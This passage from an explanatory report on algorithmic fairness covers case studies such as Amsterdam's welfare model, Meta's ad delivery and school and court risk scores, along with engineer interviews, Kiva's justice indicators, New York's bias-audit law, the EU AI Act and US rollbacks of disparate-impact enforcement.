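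Their results also suggest that if a supplier applied Karvonen and Marks's internal edit to a general assistant, the assistant might stop recognising differences that matter, and a general knowledge test might not reveal this. An employer that applied the edit only while screening CVs would run less risk.

### Metric, data or institution?

To find the source of a failure, we can ask what change would have prevented it.

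| Case | Failure | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The bias reversed in live use | Training data that resembled live applications |
| Smart Check | The gap for parents grew | Checking more groups |
| Meta | Advertisements reached fewer people | A metric that counts people and sets a minimum |
| Meta | The system had little effect on job and credit advertisements | Binding targets |
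| Wisconsin | Equally at-risk white pupils came first | Scores with the same meaning for each group |
| Wisconsin | Little clear benefit from the labels | Guidance and money for what schools should do next |
| Kentucky | Few extra releases | Judges with different incentives or less discretion |
| Hiring tests | Bias returned with realistic prompts | Tests that resemble actual use |

Some of these answers are more certain than others. Imana and colleagues showed by experiment that Meta could have reached more people, but nobody has shown that better data would have saved Smart Check. The case against the institution is strong in Kentucky, because judges had the scores and a default to follow, but most of the expected releases did not happen.

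The parity methods worked best where one organisation controlled the result and could correct it continually. Meta adjusts its bids while an advertisement is running, and the edit to a language model applies to every CV the model processes. Amsterdam's reweighting equalised the chosen metric too, but only on data the city had already collected. Continual correction is less risky for advertisements than it would be for loans, because a person who sees an unsuitable advertisement loses very little.

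Meta's case counts against the strongest version of the non-ideal critique. Its engineers reduced the skew without needing to know why the ordinary algorithm showed golf ads mostly to white users, and setting a minimum number of people reached might prevent the levelling down without any account of its history. Wisconsin and Kentucky fit the critique better. The main obstacles were what schools could offer in Wisconsin and what judges were willing to do in Kentucky, and adjusting the scores would have changed neither.

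These cases are not a representative sample, because outsiders can study only what organisations disclose or what they can test themselves. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and results, so they could document its failure in detail. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

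## How far have engineering practice, audits and law changed?

Few organisations publish their fairness work as fully as Amsterdam did, so researchers usually have to ask engineers how they do it. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate machine learning systems, and compared their answers with the method that Fazelpour and Lipton had criticised.

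The interviews took place between June and August 2023. The interviewees came from ten countries, and 14 worked in the Global South. Their projects covered agriculture, the environment, education, finance, human resources, public health and public services. Ten worked for companies, and the others for universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies. All of them already did some work on responsible machine learning, because Mothilal and colleagues excluded people who only hoped to. The group therefore probably paid more attention to fairness than most engineers do.

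### What engineers said

Many interviewees had little control over their data. Eight received it from government organisations on secure servers and knew little about how it was collected. A public health engineer said the team changed labels describing real people, mostly for statistical convenience, without knowing whether this was acceptable. Nine said the usual approach was to try many methods and keep the one that gave the least biased results and agreed with what they already believed.

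Seventeen interviewees said their bosses were not available to discuss technical decisions that could affect fairness. A data scientist at a human resources company tried to explain an assumption that might change the model's predictions for some people. Colleagues replied that the assumption was fine as long as the model performed well and the software for explaining its predictions produced good plots.

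Seven interviewees said engineers had no incentive to think hard about the questions on ethics checklists, and ten had grown tired of pushing for fairness with little support. A data scientist at a consultancy said that "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it". Time and money were also short. Sixteen said fairness work needs good computing facilities, because engineers have to retrain and retest their models. The leader of a public health team admitted that delivering a model quickly mattered more than delivering it responsibly, since the government would not wait.

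Mothilal and colleagues found that 16 interviewees focused on applying fairness metrics and often did not ask whether machine learning suited the problem. Only three said they carefully considered the ethical implications of each modelling step. Fifteen did not use metrics to find out how to collect better data, although Fazelpour and Lipton had valued metrics mainly as diagnostics.

Most interviewees did not follow the standard method from beginning to end. Twelve had looked for particular faults in their data or models and tried to correct them. Nine worked on concrete problems instead of trying to reach an ideal, and eight judged their work by whether it solved those problems. One researcher who studied how to predict stress, for example, doubted that heart rate, breathing, sleep and a few questions about someone's day captured enough of what was going on in the body. This researcher questioned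 the model's basis before asking whether its errors were equal. The interviewees seldom wrote such reasoning down, so their colleagues could not check or learn from it.

It can be hard to tell which reasoning counts as ideal. One team leader would deploy a model that identified far fewer of the women who needed help than of the men, as long as it did better than the existing process for both. Mothilal and colleagues present this as an example of how idealised assumptions lead to misguided interventions. Sen would probably have approved of the team leader's reasoning, because it was based on comparing two available options instead of measuring the distance to parity. Another interviewee's worry still applies to it, that a model "creates two tiers in the system" if it helps one group and leaves another where it was.

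Interviews by Mothilal and colleagues support part of what Fazelpour and Lipton said about the field. Engineers often treated fairness as something to measure and correct after they had chosen the model's task, but their methods were much less orderly than those in research papers. Because the researchers interviewed people only once, they cannot show whether practice had changed since 2020.

### Writing down the assumptions

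Mothilal and colleagues propose a way for engineers to record this informal reasoning by identifying five kinds of item and linking them. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness can serve as an example.

| Item | What the engineer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable property | A specific fault in the data | Cost understates how ill Black patients are |
| Intervention | What the team did about the fault | Predict illness instead of cost |
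| Known assumption | What must be true for this to work | Medical records are equally complete for both groups |
| Realised goal | What the team expects to achieve | Equally ill patients get the same score |
| Abstract value | The ideal behind the goal | Equity |

Engineers first diagnose faults in the data. They then record which goals and values each fault threatens, which interventions address it, and under what assumptions. They repeat these steps as they learn more, and keep a history of what they changed and why. The claim that meeting a goal will serve a value is a hypothesis, in Anderson's sense. Giving equally ill patients the same score might turn out not to make care more equitable, for instance if the extra help does little for them.

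Such a record would show the assumptions next to the result, making it harder to mistake a good metric for a fair system. A manager or a doctor could see that the remedy depends on complete medical records and say whether they are complete. But the method starts from faults in the data, whereas Anderson starts from people's complaints. The engineer at the imaginary benefits office could record every fault in the data and still miss that the course barely helped ill claimants, or that a licensing board was keeping others out of work.

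Nobody has yet shown that the method changes what organisations do. Mothilal and colleagues suggest displaying the links as an interactive diagram, but acknowledge that it might become unmanageable for a large system. The diagram would also do little to help the 17 interviewees whose managers had no time to discuss these issues.

### Toolkits and familiar datasets

Software toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 have made metrics and debiasing methods easy to apply. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), by Wesley Deng and colleagues, studied how engineers use them. According to Mothilal and colleagues, it found that engineers' choices depended heavily on personal experience and beliefs, and that some engineers reformulated their problem to fit the toolkit. An engineer at the benefits office, for example, might replace the question of whom the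 course would help with a yes-or-no prediction of unemployment. The toolkit would then report a gap between groups, but the office would no longer be asking the more useful question.

Documentation has similar limits. Many teams write a model card, a short statement of a model's purpose, performance and limitations. Seven of the 22 interviewees said the cards they wrote or read did not explain how the team had reached its decisions. One described a project that used satellite images to decide which places most needed roads. Four or five people had drawn the area boundaries, and if they had left out land where residents needed a road, nobody on the team would have known. The interviewee thought that recording these decisions and their shortcomings would have made the team more accountable.

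Researchers also continued to rely on a small number of old datasets. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues surveyed more than 200 datasets in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) and found that the three most popular were Adult (from the 1994 US census), COMPAS and German Credit. German Credit describes 1,000 loans from the 1970s. Researchers have often used it to study discrimination between men and women, although one of its codes covers both single men and some women, so nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from it. Reducing a gap in such data reveals very little about present-day lending, though it might reveal something about the method used.

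Some recent research follows a model into use. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), begins with metrics and the sources of bias, and identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. It then describes a system, built with the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for offering people rental assistance before they ask for it. The system resembles what Hans de Zwart wanted from Amsterdam, an algorithm that finds people who are missing out on help. One thesis cannot show a trend, and the survey of datasets stops too early to show one either.

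### Indicators of justice at Kiva

A few organisations have tried to measure more than gaps between groups. Kiva, an American non-profit, lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to six million borrowers. Its recommendation algorithm influences which borrowers a lender sees, and therefore who gets funded.

Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. One of the researchers also works for Kiva. The employees considered two tasks: ordering the search results for a new lender and choosing loans for a personalised email to an existing one. They listed what would make each task fair, picked the three most important factors, and discussed who would gain or lose from prioritising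 each one.

The researchers organised the answers using a theory psychologists developed to study how employers treat staff. It distinguishes distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (how people make decisions) and interactional justice (how they treat those affected).

| | What employees disagreed about | What Kiva could track |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Appealing photographs help lenders identify with borrowers but favour those with good pictures | Features of photographs, and the depth of information about each loan |
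| Procedural | Whether Kiva should promote neglected loans or leave the choice to lenders | The share of lenders who search for themselves instead of following recommendations |
| Distributive | Whether to judge outcomes by numbers or by how people experience them | Funding rates by region and type of borrower, and people's views of what is fair |

One employee said that deciding for lenders which loans were fair or worthwhile was like "playing God". Another suggested copying farmers' markets that rotate sellers between stalls so that each gets a good position for part of the year. Some worried that personalised recommendations would keep showing lenders the same kinds of loan, while others replied that showing people what they like brings in more money for borrowers.

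The workshops covered complaints that parity measures miss. For example, a borrower can object to a demeaning description of her life even if Kiva describes everyone that way. But when the employees had to choose their main indicators, the most popular were how many visitors became lenders and how often loans close to their deadline or target got funded. These figures matter to borrowers, who need their loans funded. Any lending website would also want to track them, though, and they could improve even while borrowers in one country went unfunded.

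Kiva was a favourable place to try this, since its mission is to widen access to finance and its staff discuss fairness regularly. Even so, the work produced only a list of indicators. The researchers plan to build a dashboard to display the indicators but have not yet tested whether it would change any decision. No borrowers or lenders took part, because Kiva's privacy rules made lenders hard to recruit and the borrowers are spread across dozens of countries and languages. Kiva employees therefore had to speak for both groups, whose complaints a non-ideal theorist would want to hear first.

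### New York City's bias audits

If engineers work on fairness only when required to, the content of the rules matters a great deal. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the United States. The council passed it in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool each year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

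The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, women's selection rate is 75% of men's. This would fail the 80% rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may publish the figure and keep using the tool.

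For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 100%. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them belong to Group A and four to Group B, Group B's chance of an interview is a quarter of Group A's.

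The city's rules also allow several employers to rely on one audit of their combined data. Combined data can hide failures. In the study of Pymetrics, a tool that passed the 80% rule overall still failed it for some individual positions. An auditor need not check whether the tool predicts job performance, why a ratio is low, or what recruiters do with the scores. The required statistics cover only the tool, but the notice to candidates must also tell them how to request another way of applying. The employer can refuse the request.

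Very few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company that has a recruiter look at every score can conclude that it needs no audit. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish an audit, since rejected applicants could use the figure in court.

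The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, and rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they never learn of.

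Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and the firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also reports that the city is moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete strategy for regulating it. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still consist mostly of impact ratios.

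### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers much more of the decision process. It classifies many uses of AI in hiring, education, policing, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Companies that supply such systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups.

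Some duties fall on the organisations that use the systems. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, or a bank first uses one to score borrowers, it generally has to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers the process in which the organisation will use the system, who may be harmed, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. People significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties address several of the traps Selbst and colleagues described, because they require organisations to consider the people and procedures around a model.

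European data protection law generally forbids organisations to process sensitive information such as a person's ethnicity, religion or health, so a supplier may be unable to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Article 10(5) makes an exception when the information is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The supplier must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the information, keep it from other organisations, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why it was needed.

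A supplier could use this exception to count errors for each ethnic group instead of guessing ethnicity from names and addresses. But the supplier has to obtain that information first, and people may reasonably refuse to give it. As originally written, the exception applied only to suppliers, so a bank that bought a model could not rely on it to test the model on the bank's own customers. Amsterdam's experience shows how differently a model can behave on new applicants.

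In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI and to systems outside the high-risk category. It also proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay the duties for hiring, credit and similar uses until December 2027.

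It is therefore too early to measure compliance. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability comprehensive, but he wonders whether companies will respond with "compliance theater". A bank could describe its lending process accurately, assign someone to oversee the model and still never ask whether its loans leave borrowers better off. The Act gives regulators more to examine than a table of ratios, so its effect will depend heavily on whether they examine that material.

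### The American retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact claims had long offered another way to look beyond statistics under American federal law, because a gap between groups is only the start of the inquiry. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims as little priority as the law allowed, and several agencies have since gone further.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that the department thought the guidelines effectively pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion.

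*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the three limits on liability that the office recommended. Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, had caused the disparity. They would also have to identify a less harmful, equally effective alternative.

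In the opinion, as in critiques of fairness metrics, a gap alone is insufficient evidence of wrongdoing, and its cause matters. But the opinion uses that cause for a different purpose. Suppose a lender refuses more people in Group B because their employers underpay them. Fazelpour and Lipton would ask what the lender could do and how much of the burden it should bear. A court applying the opinion's reasoning to lending would treat the wages as an outside factor and probably end the inquiry there. The same reasoning might have weakened the case against Duke Power, since unequal schools were a large part of why fewer Black applicants had diplomas.

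The opinion leaves employers liable for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. A tool that rewards candidates for having a bookshelf behind them might therefore still be unlawful, if someone could show that it harmed a protected group. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue their employers, although they will get less help from the government.

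Other agencies have taken similar steps. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission justified this by saying that these cases exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring. The 80% rule comes from federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978.

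In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its November 2025 proposal covered disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying for credit, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Such programmes are among the few ways an American lender could openly direct credit to people harmed by past discrimination. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case.

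The government may also stop collecting some of the figures that reveal disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many workers of each sex and race they employ in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted two to one in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency argued that the figures were unnecessary for enforcing the law and might even encourage discrimination. The reports could not show whether a hiring model was fair, because they count employees and leave out rejected applicants, but investigators could use them to help decide which employers to examine.

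American employers face conflicting pressures. New York City requires some of them to calculate and publish ratios by race, while federal agencies treat close attention to such ratios as a possible cause of discrimination. An employer that changes a model to improve its ratio could get into trouble with federal officials. Removing a requirement unrelated to the job would be less risky, however that affected the ratio.

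### Has the fairness movement prevented harm?

Narayanan describes writing his textbook with Barocas and Hardt as five years of disillusionment. He concludes that the movement of researchers, journalists and civil rights groups has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He found it surprisingly hard to name many cases that people could both understand and adequately remedy as discrimination.

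He thinks a disparity is often a symptom of a failing institution. Courts and welfare offices need reform movements of their own, and those movements have had mixed results. Kentucky and Wisconsin support his view, because the scores were not the main obstacle there.

Some people have no good way to contest a decision. A scandal over false accusations of welfare fraud that involved an automated system brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Baumann notes that Australia's "robodebt" system miscalculated how much people owed in overpaid benefits, and the government pursued them for the money. Equal error rates would have done little for someone with a false debt and nobody to appeal to. Explanations and appeals need staff, but organisations often buy automated systems to save on staff. Narayanan has seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print that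 requires a person to make the final decision.

His third reason is political. How far Amazon should make up for segregation, for example, is a question about redistribution, which many Americans oppose. Fairness metrics seemed to offer a way around that dispute, because people could use them to present redistribution as a technical correction or the enforcement of existing law. Narayanan recalls Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

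The events of 2025 and 2026 fit that warning. The Office of Legal Counsel described the EEOC's approach as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", which is close to what Barocas expected opponents to say about parity. But disparate impact had been controversial for decades before anyone applied it to machine learning, so algorithmic fairness probably did not cause the retreat. The retreat is also a problem for the alternatives, since algorithmic reparation, for example, is more openly redistributive than demographic parity and would presumably meet at least as much resistance.

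Narayanan acknowledges some successes, such as Meta's system for housing advertisements and the changes British police made to their risk tool. He credits the movement with the public pressure and legal threats that led to them. He does not count the harms that automated decisions have caused or that the movement has prevented, so his judgement of how much has changed ("minimally") is based on well-known cases. Those cases may give too gloomy a picture, because outsiders usually don't hear about it when a company finds a bias in testing and abandons a model before anyone uses it.

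The interviews and the New York results suggest that this doesn't happen very often. Engineers said they worked on fairness when someone demanded it, and New York, the first city to require bias audits, got 18 of them from 391 employers.

The US Internal Revenue Service is a better example for the movement's defenders. Researchers had traced much of the racial gap in its audits to its focus on the Earned Income Tax Credit. In September 2023, after that research, Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce audits aimed at that credit.
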